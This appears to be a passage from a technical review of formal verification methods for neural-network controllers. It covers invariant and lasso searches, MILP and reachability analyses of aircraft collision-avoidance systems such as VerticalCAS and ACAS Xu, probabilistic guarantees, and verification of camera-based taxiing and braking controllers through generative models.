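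An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system never leaves. A condition that holds throughout the set therefore always holds, and if a condition holds nowhere in the set, the property that it eventually holds is false.

LTL also has an "until" operator without a time limit and a related operator, "releases". "ψ releases φ" requires φ to hold up to and including the step at which ψ first holds, or forever if ψ never does.

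| Evidence | Always φ | Eventually φ | φ until ψ | ψ releases φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths of limited length | can refute | can prove | can prove or refute | can prove or refute |
| Lasso | – | can refute | can refute | can refute |
| Inductive invariant | can prove | can refute | can refute | can prove |

Each search can also end without an answer. A system may never meet a condition and never return exactly to an earlier state, so there is no lasso to find.

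The lasso search also has an error in its published form. At each step, it computes the set of states that the system can reach without having met the condition, and it reports a violation if two of these sets overlap. For example, a counter that starts at 1 or 2 and falls by 1 at each step always reaches 0. But 1 is both a possible starting state and the state that follows 2, so the sets overlap and the algorithm reports that the counter may never reach 0. The overlap comes from two different paths, neither of which loops. A correct program has to follow a single path and require its state at one step to equal its state at an earlier one.

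### Two ways to search for an invariant

One search, the fixed-point search of 2018, adds reachable states until it finds no new ones. The search never ends in the earlier example of a number that starts at exactly 1 and halves at every step.

The other search starts from all conceivable states and narrows them down. Suppose the number could be anywhere from 0 to 8 and must never exceed 1.5. Wherever it starts, it is at most 4 after one step, 2 after two and 1 after three. It is safe from the third step onwards, so the tool only has to check the earlier steps from the real starting state.

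This search fails if the system has an unsafe state that it cannot leave. Suppose 8 were an exception that stayed at 8 forever. The search could then never exclude 8, although a number that starts at 1 never reaches 8. Neither search would succeed on this system, even though the range from 0 to 1 is an invariant that proves it safe. A more sophisticated search might find this invariant, but the problem is undecidable, so no search can settle every case.

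### Results without a time limit

Hosseini and colleagues tested the invariant searches on a cart that an agent pushes left or right to balance a pole. The cart must always stay within 1 unit of the centre, and the pole's angle must never exceed ε. (As printed, the formula limits the angle on one side only.) They tried four values of ε, from π/40 to π/10, and searched up to nine steps:

- With one recurrent layer of 16 units, the tool found a violation for every ε in two to three seconds.
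- With one layer of 32 units, it proved the requirement for π/40 in 41 seconds. It took 7,571 seconds for π/20 and ran out of time for π/30 and π/10, although the proof for π/40 already covers all the larger angles.
- With two layers of 16 units, it proved the requirement for every ε in 5 to 12 seconds.

The last result would mean that the agent balances the pole forever, but the published details are inconsistent. For three of the four angles, the narrowing search ended at its first step, which happens in the published algorithm only if every conceivable state already meets the requirement. But the requirement limits the cart's position to between −1 and 1, and the position can range from −4.8 to 4.8. The tool must have used a smaller range or a different version of the algorithm, so it is unclear exactly what these proofs cover.

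The test for "eventually" was a pendulum that starts in an uncertain position. The agent has to swing it up to within a given distance of its highest point. Bound propagation alone settled none of the questions. For a network with two recurrent layers of ten units, the tool took 8,626 seconds to settle the least demanding of the four distances and ran out of time on the other three. The pendulum has many possible starting states, so the error in the lasso search matters here. If the tool follows the published algorithm, some of the violations it reports may not exist.

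Both tasks also involve sines and cosines, which the tool, like NSVerify, has to approximate, and the errors can build up over time. An invariant can still give a proof for the real equations because it depends on only one step at a time. If every step of the approximate system ends inside the set with a margin of at least one step's error, the real system cannot leave the set either. A lasso is more fragile because even a tiny error can prevent the real system from returning to exactly the same state.

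### Estimates instead of proofs

Agents with memory remain difficult to verify. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists recurrent networks and multi-agent systems among the main open challenges. It also lists Transformers, which are not piecewise-linear.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give up exact proof to gain speed. For a given situation, such as an agent next to an obstacle, their method estimates what share of the agent's possible memories would lead it to make a wrong move. It samples memories at random and uses a classifier, based on memories recorded while the agent was learning, to discard those the agent could not have in that situation. In the smallest test, the estimated share was about 1.4% with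 this filter and 24% without it.

These tests come closer to collision avoidance than those of 2025, because the agent has to cross a grid without hitting fixed obstacles. Marzari and Marchesini compared their method with an existing bound-based verifier that they had adapted to the task. The verifier took 223 seconds on a 4 × 4 grid with four memory units in the agent, and 1,050 seconds on an 8 × 8 grid with eight. It did not finish within 45 minutes on a 16 × 16 grid with 12. The new method took less than 0.03 seconds on each grid, which cannot include the time needed to train the classifier.

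On the largest grid, the method estimated that 0.8% of the possible memories lead to a collision, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points at 99% confidence. The classifier was wrong in 1.6% of its test cases, so the agent might never have the memories that appeared to cause collisions. The agent may therefore never make a wrong move, but the estimate does not prove this.

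## Other methods tried on aircraft collision avoidance, 2019 to 2026

The exact proofs for a single aircraft with VerticalCAS cover at most ten seconds and start from a four-foot range of altitudes. Julian and Kochenderfer had already covered whole encounters in 2019 by using an over-approximation, which can produce false alarms. Other researchers have since searched backwards from collisions, based proofs on a rule for safe actions, or calculated the probability of failure.

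### Dividing every encounter into cells

Julian and Kochenderfer split the possible values of h, ḣ and τ into 653,600 box-shaped cells, with the smallest near h = 0. They then used ReluVal, a verification tool for single networks, to find every advisory that each of the nine networks can give in each cell. This took 52.5 million queries and 5.5 hours of processor time.

The method then moves forward one second at a time. It assumes that an advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it, computes the region where the aircraft could be a second later, and marks every cell that region touches. Both the assumption and the rounding to whole cells can add states that the aircraft never reach.

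To keep the region small, Julian and Kochenderfer use the fact that the pilot's acceleration changes h and ḣ together. It cancels out of this combination:

2h′ + ḣ′ = 2h − ḣ

Suppose h is between 200 and 210 feet, ḣ is between 0 and 2 ft/s, and the pilot accelerates downwards at 10.2 to 14.2 ft/s². Bounding each variable separately puts h′ between 203.1 and 217.1 and ḣ′ between −14.2 and −8.2. But h′ = 203.1 and ḣ′ = −14.2 cannot occur together, because 2h′ + ḣ′ must be between 398 and 420, and these values give 392.

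The search started at τ = 40, with the intruder anywhere within 3,000 feet vertically and the ownship climbing or descending at up to 2,500 ft/min. At every later second, a new intruder could also appear from above or below. When τ reached 0, no marked cell contained a near mid-air collision. The search continued because the aircraft might then fly along together. After another 29 seconds the set of marked cells stopped changing, so the proof holds for any length of time. The exact fixed-point search of 2018 may never end, but this one has finitely many cells, so its sets must at least start to repeat.

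In the basic test, a pilot told to climb or descend accelerates at exactly 12.2 ft/s², or 13.4 after a strengthened advisory. With "Clear of Conflict", the pilot may accelerate at up to 3 ft/s² in either direction. Julian and Kochenderfer then widened all these ranges by δ on each side:

| δ (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation at τ = 0 (ft) | Smallest separation in the final set (ft) | Proved safe |
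|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 530 | yes |
| 2 | 215 | 510 | yes |
| 4 | 113 | 420 | yes |
| 5 | 101 | 420 | yes |
| 6 | 12 | – | no |

At δ = 5, the ranges include every acceleration in the one-aircraft MILP tests and all the values between them. The proof does not apply to those tests, however, because Julian and Kochenderfer's networks have 25 units per layer instead of 20. It is also consistent with the violations that VenMAS found, which occur long before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

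The failure at δ = 6 may be real or a false alarm. An exact method would in principle determine which, but it would have to cover 40 steps from a very large starting region.

The same method was harder to apply to HorizontalCAS, a companion system that advises turns, where it needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. It proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart when the ownship flies at 200 ft/s, the intruder flies straight at 185 ft/s and turn rates are exact. This proof has no time limit either. It also holds if intruders first appear anywhere outside a circle that reaches 11,600 feet ahead of the ownship and 2,000 feet behind it.

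A collision became possible when the turn rates were allowed to vary slightly more. Julian and Kochenderfer trained new networks that give more alerts, and proved them safe when both aircraft's turn rates could vary by 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety when the two aircraft flew at the same speed, or when there were position errors of up to 5%. The position errors also made the network analysis about a hundred times slower.

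### VerticalCAS in the yearly competition

The closed-loop competition has used VerticalCAS since at least 2020. It uses the same starting states and safety requirement as the first MILP tests, and checks the requirement once per second for the first ten seconds.

This task provides the closest comparison between exact and approximate methods. *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson et al., 2020) reports that VenMAS took part in 2020 with all three of the pilot's accelerations available at every step. The 2026 tools that attempted the task, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, compute over-approximations and assume that the pilot follows a fixed rule, either always choosing the middle acceleration or always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closest together. JuliaReach covers only the middle acceleration.

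| Starting climb rate (ft/s) | All accelerations (VenMAS, 2020) | Least favourable acceleration (2026) | Middle acceleration (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | safe | safe | safe |
| −22.5 | unsafe after 3 seconds | unsafe | safe |
| −25.5 | unsafe after 2 to 4 seconds | unsafe | unsafe |
| −28.5 | unsafe after 2 to 5 seconds | unsafe | unsafe |

The verdicts are consistent, because the pilot in VenMAS's violations does not always choose accelerations by a fixed rule. For example, from −25.5 ft/s, VenMAS found a path that ends at h = −97.4 after four seconds. The figures show that the pilot chooses the middle acceleration in the third second and the weakest in the others.

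According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA and CROWN-Reach needed less than 0.4 seconds for each question in 2026, and JuliaReach at most 0.02 seconds. All three ran on the same server, so their times are comparable for the middle acceleration, although CORA and JuliaReach needed custom code for a system that switches between networks. VenMAS took 1.3 to 4.2 seconds for each climb rate, but this is not comparable with the other times because it ran on a desktop computer and covered every sequence of accelerations instead of one.

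The starting set is also unusually easy for methods that over-approximate. CROWN-Reach confirmed that only one advisory was possible at each step, so it never had to combine the effects of conflicting advisories.

In 2020, another tool, NNV, classified the aircraft as unsafe from all four climb rates, even with the middle acceleration. VenMAS's proof and the 2026 results contradict this for −19.5 ft/s, so NNV's result there was probably a false alarm, unless its model of the task was wrong.

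Approximate tools have improved greatly on a task about cars. A car controlled by a neural network must keep a safe distance for five seconds from a car ahead that suddenly brakes. The network makes 50 decisions in that time. In 2020, VenMAS proved the car safe in 29 seconds, while NNV could not rule out a violation. ReachNN*, an approximate tool, succeeded only after replacing the controller with a simpler network trained to imitate it, and took 529 seconds. By 2026, all four participating tools could verify the original controller, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

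Repeated approximation is difficult because each step encloses the reachable states in a simple shape and the next step has to start from that whole shape, so the overestimate grows. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, call this the wrapping effect. Their tool, DeepNNC, avoids it by running the whole system from selected starting points and using a limit on how quickly the result can change between them. If two points 0.2 apart give results of 3 and 4, and the result changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, it cannot fall below 3 anywhere between them. DeepNNC estimates this limit, so its conclusions are only as reliable as the estimate.

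Another advantage of the approximate tools in the car task is that they follow the motion continuously, whereas VenMAS replaced the equations with discrete steps. The gaps between steps also matter for VerticalCAS, where all these methods check the altitude only once a second. With the middle acceleration from h = −129 and a climb rate of −22.5 ft/s, h is −102.8 after two seconds and −103.8 after three, but rises to about −102.0 in between. From a slightly closer start, the ownship could enter the 100-foot band and leave it between two checks.

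Nonlinear equations also limit MILP. In 2020, VenMAS had no result for an airplane model with 12 variables. In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation in a version of that task within seven seconds. These tools look for violations by simulation, so exact methods are not the only ones that can produce concrete counterexamples. But if simulation finds no violation and the over-approximation of the reachable states still touches the unsafe region, it remains unknown whether the system is safe.

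### Searching backwards from a collision

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on neural networks that compress the table of an early prototype, and these networks became a standard test for verification tools. Most work on them verified single outputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether the networks prevent collisions and found that they do not.

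Their method changes the system slightly by rounding the positions, headings and speeds before a network receives them. If it rounds positions to multiples of 500 feet, for example, every position in a 500-foot square produces the same input. One run of the network then gives the advice for the whole square, whatever the network's size or type. The number of possible inputs is still very large, so Bak and Tran start with the collisions and work backwards:

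1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets by position, speed and heading. A collision here means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost their vertical separation.
2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the turn that the ownship was making.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the networks would have advised that turn.
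4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart.

If no set has any earlier states left to search, the rounded system is safe with no time limit. If the search reaches ten nautical miles, where ACAS Xu is not yet active, it has found a path from a normal starting state to a collision. That path applies to the rounded system, so Bak and Tran refined the rounding until they also found collisions in the original system.

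The starting set is much larger than in any of the MILP tests. The ownship may fly at any constant speed from 100 to 1,200 ft/s, and the intruder may come from any direction at up to 1,200 ft/s. The intruder is assumed to fly straight, the sensors to be perfect, and the ownship to turn immediately at exactly the advised rate. These assumptions favour the system, which would weaken a proof but strengthens a counterexample, because the networks fail even under ideal conditions.

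With a narrower range of ownship speeds, the method can also prove the rounded system safe. The proof applies to the original networks only if the deployed system rounds its inputs in the same way, and it covers only the moments, once a second, when the system is active. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 ft/s each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two of those moments. Bak and Tran suggest enlarging the sets to cover the time in between.

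They describe the method as sound and complete, meaning that as the rounding gets finer, it eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original one. In theory, a path could continue backwards forever without reaching a valid starting state, but they observed no such case.

### Backward search with several learned policies

A backward search can also use MILP. Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, search for the relative positions of two agents that lead to a collision one step later. The agents move in two dimensions, and each is controlled by its own ReLU network.

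A forward search that over-approximates with convex shapes raises a false alarm when an agent can avoid an obstacle by passing either left or right of it. The smallest convex shape that contains both paths also contains the obstacle, even if the agent always avoids it.

If p is the position of one agent relative to the other, the backward method chooses a direction a and solves one MILP:

minimise a · p now, subject to a collision at the next step

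The constraints describe both networks and both agents' movements. The solution gives a line that has, on one side, all the positions from which the agents could collide at the next step. Solving the problem for several directions produces a polygon around those positions. If the polygon lies entirely inside the collision zone, only agents that have already collided can collide at the next step, so agents that start outside the zone never collide. As in a proof by invariant, checking one step is enough for unlimited time, so the number of binary variables does not grow with the length of the run.

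In the main test, two agents had learned to imitate a standard collision-avoidance algorithm on a ten-by-ten field. Their networks closely reproduced the algorithm's outputs, but the method could not prove the agents safe. Simulation confirmed that some positions lead to a collision. The analysis took 11.2 seconds for positions known to within 0.5, which is also each agent's radius.

Although the system is unsafe as a whole, the polygon is still useful while the agents are moving, because a small linear program can check whether their current positions lie inside it. The check takes about 1.4 milliseconds because it no longer involves the networks. If the positions lie outside the polygon, the agents are guaranteed not to collide at the next step, but a warning that they lie inside may be a false alarm because the polygon is an over-approximation.

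For more than two agents, the method analyses each pair separately:

| Agents | Pairs | Time per pair (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 202 |
| 4 | 6 | 218 |
| 6 | 15 | 265 |
| 8 | 28 | 251 |
| 10 | 45 | 322 |

Analysing all 45 pairs would take about four hours in sequence, or about five and a half minutes in parallel. The monolithic encoding for VCAS[2] instead lists every combination of the agents' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. But Dong and colleagues did not train the agents in this test to avoid each other, so the test measures only running time. Whether the method can prove ten agents safe when they do avoid each other remains untested.

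Dong and colleagues call their algorithm the first to verify collision avoidance for several agents with neural networks. The VCAS[2] experiments of 2020 had already verified the vertical separation of two aircraft following advice from neural networks, though only for a few steps. They also covered what one pilot can ensure whatever the other chooses. This question does not arise in Dong and colleagues' backward method, where every agent does what its network outputs.

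### Proving a rule and checking that the network obeys it

An engineer can first prove that a rule keeps the aircraft safe and then verify that the network always follows that rule, so the proof about the aircraft's motion does not have to include the network.

Suppose an aircraft is descending towards a level intruder at v ft/s, and its pilot can slow the descent at 8.05 ft/s². The aircraft loses v²/16.1 feet while levelling off. At 25 ft/s this is about 39 feet, and one more second of descent takes another 25. To keep a margin of 100 feet, a rule could allow that extra second only if the aircraft is at least 164 feet above the intruder. An aircraft that always obeys the general version of this rule, which covers other descent speeds, stays at least 100 feet above the intruder at every instant. The network then only has to satisfy a condition on a single output, which is that it must advise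 the pilot to level off when the aircraft is below the height limit.

A control envelope is a rule that permits several actions and excludes the dangerous ones. Jeannin and colleagues had proved one safe for aircraft collision avoidance in differential dynamic logic, which describes both continuous motion and discrete decisions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, check ReLU networks for vertical collision avoidance against such an envelope. Their tool, N³V, combines a verifier for single networks with general logic solvers.

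The method can give proofs for unlimited, continuous time and can also reveal bad advice. In one case, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 ft/min or faster, and the network then unsafely advised a strengthened descent at the same rate.

The finding does not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS. They followed the aircraft from τ = 40, so they covered only situations that could arise under the networks' own advice. Teuber and colleagues aim to cover every state from which a collision is still avoidable, including states the networks' advice might never lead to. This guarantee is stronger and is useful if the pilot has ignored earlier advice, but a network can fail to meet it without causing a collision from a normal start.

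The main drawback is that the envelope needs its own proof for each kind of system. An envelope may also be stricter than necessary and reject some harmless actions. The MILP method needs no envelope, but it could not directly encode the rule in the example because v² is not piecewise-linear.

### Probabilities

All the methods so far treat an unlikely event in the same way as a common one. In the VerticalCAS example with a climb rate of −22.5 ft/s and h starting at −129, four of the 27 sequences of accelerations bring the ownship too close after three seconds. A yes-or-no verdict is the same however likely these sequences are. Their total probability is 4/27, or about 15%, if all three accelerations are equally likely each second, and about 9% if the middle one has a probability of one half and the others one quarter each.

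*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* applies this idea to networks based on VerticalCAS. It assumes that the intruder accelerates at −g/8, 0 or g/8 with equal probability, instead of flying level. Julian and Kochenderfer had given zero acceleration a probability of one half when they computed the table behind their networks. Such guarantees depend on these assumptions, and real pilots may not follow either pattern.

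*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) computes an upper limit on the probability that an agent that chooses its actions at random will fail within k steps. The method groups similar states into regions and uses MILP to find the lowest and highest probability of each action in a region. For example, if the chance of a fatal action is between 1% and 3% at each of two steps, the chance of failure is at most 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%. If the limits are too wide to be useful, the method splits the regions.

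Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, remove the time limit and check whether the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state can exceed a given threshold. They name the lack of probabilities as a limitation of earlier closed-loop methods, including the MILP method. In their systems, an adversary chooses among an action's possible outcomes, and each outcome can itself be random.

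Vinzent and colleagues' algorithm starts with a crude model that distinguishes only safe and unsafe states, and looks for a way to exceed the limit in it. If the real system cannot behave that way, the algorithm adds a condition to the model that rules the behavior out, and tries again. The state variables must be whole numbers within fixed ranges, so the number of states is finite and the undecidability results do not apply. The algorithm found useful upper and lower limits on benchmarks adapted from their earlier work on systems without probabilities. Existing probabilistic model checkers solved almost none of these problems when the team encoded them directly.

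### Games between agents that perceive through networks

Probabilities also change what one agent can achieve against another. In the earlier example, two aircraft are at the same altitude and each pilot must move 60 feet up or down. The ownship cannot ensure a safe separation. But if both pilots choose at the same moment and the ownship's pilot tosses a coin, the aircraft separate with probability one half whatever the intruder does, and no other strategy guarantees a higher probability.

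*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022), by Yan, Santos and colleagues, studies agents that combine neural networks with explicit rules. In a concurrent stochastic game, agents choose actions simultaneously and outcomes are random. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so applied to aircraft, this approach would treat the intruder as an opponent. This gives a cautious estimate, since real pilots both want to avoid a collision.

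*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) covers agents that do not see the whole state. The definition of ability used in the VCAS[2] tests does not account for this restriction. However, these tests can give an exact yes or no for every starting state in a region, without assigning probabilities to a pilot's actions.

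## From a few numbers to camera images, 2021 to 2026

The networks in VCAS[2] take four exact numbers as input, while a colour camera image of 200 by 360 pixels, the size used in one system for taxiing aircraft, contains 216,000.

Camera images pose other problems besides the number of inputs. The MILP method requires linear constraints on the inputs, but no such constraints describe every picture a camera might take from two metres left of a runway's centre line, because the picture also depends on the light, the weather and the skid marks in view. Limiting each pixel separately would admit mostly visual noise. The encoding also requires a formula for the next picture after the aircraft moves, and none exists. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to model the range of images a system might encounter.

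Researchers had already applied exact MILP to image networks, but only to one run of the network at a time. In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) encoded a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole picture, to check whether moving or relighting a picture of a handwritten digit could change the network's output. Formulas describe these changes, so a MILP can represent all the altered pictures. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), from Imperial College London and Boeing, later used verification tools to find the conditions under which image networks can safely estimate a landing aircraft's position and orientation.

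### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz (not the Katz of *Reluplex*), Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a neural network that produces pictures. They trained it as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. Training adjusts the generator until the second network often classifies its pictures as real.

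The generator has four inputs. Two describe the aircraft's state: its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The other two are latent variables, numbers without a fixed meaning that account for differences between pictures taken from the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

The generator's output is the controller's input, so joining the two networks gives one network with four inputs, each described by a simple range. The image becomes a layer inside the combined network.

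Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 pictures in a flight simulator, along a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They first trained a convolutional generator and then a simpler ReLU network to imitate it, because most verification tools require piecewise-linear networks. The controller's network estimates p and θ from the picture, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle φ. With p̂ and θ̂ for the estimates, the rule and the state a twentieth of a second later are:

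φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

p′ = p + 0.25 sin θ

θ′ = θ + 0.05 tan φ

The first formula uses degrees and the others use radians. If an aircraft is five metres off the centreline and parallel to it, and the network estimates both values correctly, the rule steers the aircraft 3.7 degrees back towards the line.

As in the 2019 proofs for VerticalCAS, the method divides the states into cells, here 128 × 128 = 16,384 of them. For each cell, it finds the lowest and highest steering angles that any latent values can produce. Dividing the pixel values instead would be infeasible, since even two ranges per pixel would give 2^128 cells for the 128 pixels, about 3 × 10^38.

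Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from all starting states except those near an edge and pointing away from the centre, for which the result is inconclusive. If the aircraft starts within ten metres of the centre line and ten degrees of straight ahead, the set of states it can reach shrinks to a small region around the centre. This set stops changing after 16 seconds, so the proof holds for any length of time.

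Their tool, a modified version of the verifier DeepZ, computes approximate bounds on the steering angle instead of using MILP, and splits the inputs until the bounds are within 0.0001 of the true extremes. A MILP could encode the combined network, but not the sine and tangent in the aircraft's motion. Size is another problem, because the generator has 1,024 hidden units and the controller chooses a steering angle once a second. An exact program for 16 seconds could therefore need more than 16,000 binary variables, about eight times as many as the largest pendulum program of 2018.

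### Several decisions at once

Cai, Fan and Bak made the cell method more precise in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). They tracked how the steering angle depends on the state within a cell, and followed two decisions before rounding to whole cells.

The analysis of the taxiing aircraft used nnenum, a tool that analyses ReLU networks exactly by following sets of inputs through them. It replaced the sine and tangent with linear approximations and added a margin for the approximation error.

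| Method | Cells in the final set | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' method | 661 | not reported |
| One decision at a time | 383 | 51 |
| Two decisions at a time | 240 | 3,955 |

Following two decisions was more precise than following one, but it took 77 times as long. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, only the two-decision method proved that the aircraft stays on the runway.

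Cai and colleagues' second test was a car that must stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. Its controller reads 32-by-32-pixel images and makes 20 decisions a second. The networks are larger and do not use only ReLUs, so exact analysis was infeasible. They instead used α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on approximate bounds, and divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells.

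Analysing one decision at a time proved nothing, even for a car almost 60 metres from the obstacle and nearly at rest. At 0.3 m/s, the car moves only 1.5 centimetres between decisions, but that may take it into the next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide. The method must then assume that the car could be anywhere in that cell, so the computed set of possible positions can grow by a whole cell at each decision. It reaches the obstacle after 99 decisions, or about five seconds.

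Following two decisions at a time proved 384 cells safe, and following three proved 2,669. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 other cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Reducing the rate to ten decisions a second made the car move further between roundings and left only 7.4% of the cells undecided. But this changes the system and makes it slightly less safe, with collisions from 1.7% more cells.

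### Deciding every cell

In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett settled all the remaining cells at the original rate of 20 decisions a second in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They first search each cell for a collision by simulation. If they find none, they compute bounds on where the car could go, splitting the cell where the bounds are too loose. If the bounds still don't prove the cell safe, they carry them forward only part of the way and work backwards from a collision over the remaining steps. The cell is safe if the two resulting sets of states do not overlap. They proved 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells with this backward step.

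| Study | Pictures | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | grey | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | grey | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The grey version took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on cells that Cai and colleagues could not decide. In the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells.

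A cell can have a collision even when the controller is not at fault. At full braking, the car decelerates at 7.93 m/s² and needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. By the same calculation, no controller could prevent a collision from about 32% of the starting states, and these states account for most of the cells with collisions.

The colour result also depends on Akinwande and colleagues having replaced the original perception network with a smaller convolutional one. The original uses attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of a picture and is hard to bound tightly. In a separate test, they verified 120 cells in ten GPU-hours with the convolutional network, but only ten cells with an attention network of the original size. The convolutional network was less accurate, with an average error in estimating distance of 0.38 metres, against 0.17 for the attention network.

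### Measured errors instead of pictures

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoided generating pictures. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that also guides taxiing aircraft, and replaced both the camera and the network with a table of measured errors. They ran the network on 11,108 pictures and counted how often it gave each answer:

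| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers five ranges of position. When the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network places it correctly with probability 84.2% and reads its heading as left with probability 30.4%. The model treats the position and heading estimates as independent, so both outcomes occur together with probability 0.842 × 0.304, or about 26%. The controller then steers the aircraft right, off the line.

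PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, combines the tables with simplified rules for the controller and the aircraft. It calculates how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or turn too far within a set number of steps. Checking 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. The network's size doesn't affect the checking time, because the model contains only the network's outputs.

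However, the percentages are estimates. The network never mistook left for right in 2,101 pictures, but the true rate of that error could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but could not compute them for more than four steps within two hours. They left out errors that never occurred in their data.

They also tested a guard that checks the network's internal values and takes another picture if they look unreliable. It accepted 82.1% of the pictures, and the network read the heading correctly in 76% of those, compared with 70% of all pictures. The model gives each new picture the same chance of passing, so the probability of three rejections in a row is only 0.6%, but a dirty lens could cause the guard to reject every picture.

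Errors can persist in the same way when the light is poor. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore uses separate error tables for bright and dark pictures. Using a single table would in effect mean picking the lighting at random again at every step. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) replaces each estimated error rate with a range that accounts for the uncertainty from having a limited number of pictures, and uses these ranges to block potentially unsafe actions while the system runs.

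### From generated pictures to real ones

A proof that uses a generator covers only the pictures the generator can produce. If the real camera can take other pictures, the aircraft or car may fail despite the proof. If the generator produces pictures the camera would never take, the method may raise false alarms.

Katz and colleagues measured the first problem by finding the generated picture closest to each of their 10,000 training pictures. A distance of one is equivalent to turning one white pixel black. They found a serious fault this way in an alternative generator, which appeared to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on that generator would not have covered any picture with a dash in view.

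But the comparison covers only pictures they had already collected on one runway in a simulator. They left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 after early results showed that the generator often produced flawed pictures near the limits. This barely affected the match with the training pictures, but it reduced the set of pictures that the proof covers.

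Even when generated pictures closely match real ones, a property verified on the generated pictures may not hold for the real ones, because a small change to a picture can alter a network's output. If every real picture were known to lie within some distance of a generated one, a verifier could allow for that much noise around each generated picture. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with noise in future work, but the bound on distance would still have to hold for pictures that nobody has taken.

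Akinwande and colleagues compared generators on structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical pictures. Katz and colleagues' generator scored 0.849 on the runway, and the best of the new ones 0.904. The grey braking generator, on which Akinwande and colleagues settled all 10,000 cells, scored only 0.449. The most complete result is therefore about pictures that only loosely resemble the simulated road. (Cai and colleagues did not publish the generator's training pictures, so the comparison may not be entirely fair to it.)

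Researchers disagree about how much variation a generator should include. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latent variables, arguing that their arbitrary ranges admit pictures no camera would take. Their generator produces one picture for each state, and they trained it so that the controller would act as it does on the real picture. The results were up to 69 times as precise as a GAN's. Over 20 steps, the car's path with generated pictures differed from its path with the original ones by an average of 4.45% of the range of states. However, the proof cannot cover changes in lighting because each state has only one picture.

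Akinwande and colleagues instead made the latent variable in their generator of colour braking images represent the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. The proof is also conservative, because the verified model lets the sun move anywhere in that range between two images a twentieth of a second apart. It does not cover rain or unfamiliar roads.

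Some scenes can be modelled with geometry instead of training. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) modelled how a runway appears to a landing aircraft's camera and joined that model to the controller. Geng and colleagues note that such models work well for structured scenes like runways but poorly for others.

No formal guarantee yet connects any of these trained generators to a real camera. Geng and colleagues propose a statistical bound on how far the real system could differ from the generated one, but have not derived it. Akinwande and colleagues have so far tested their generators only on simulated images, so they plan to train on real camera data.
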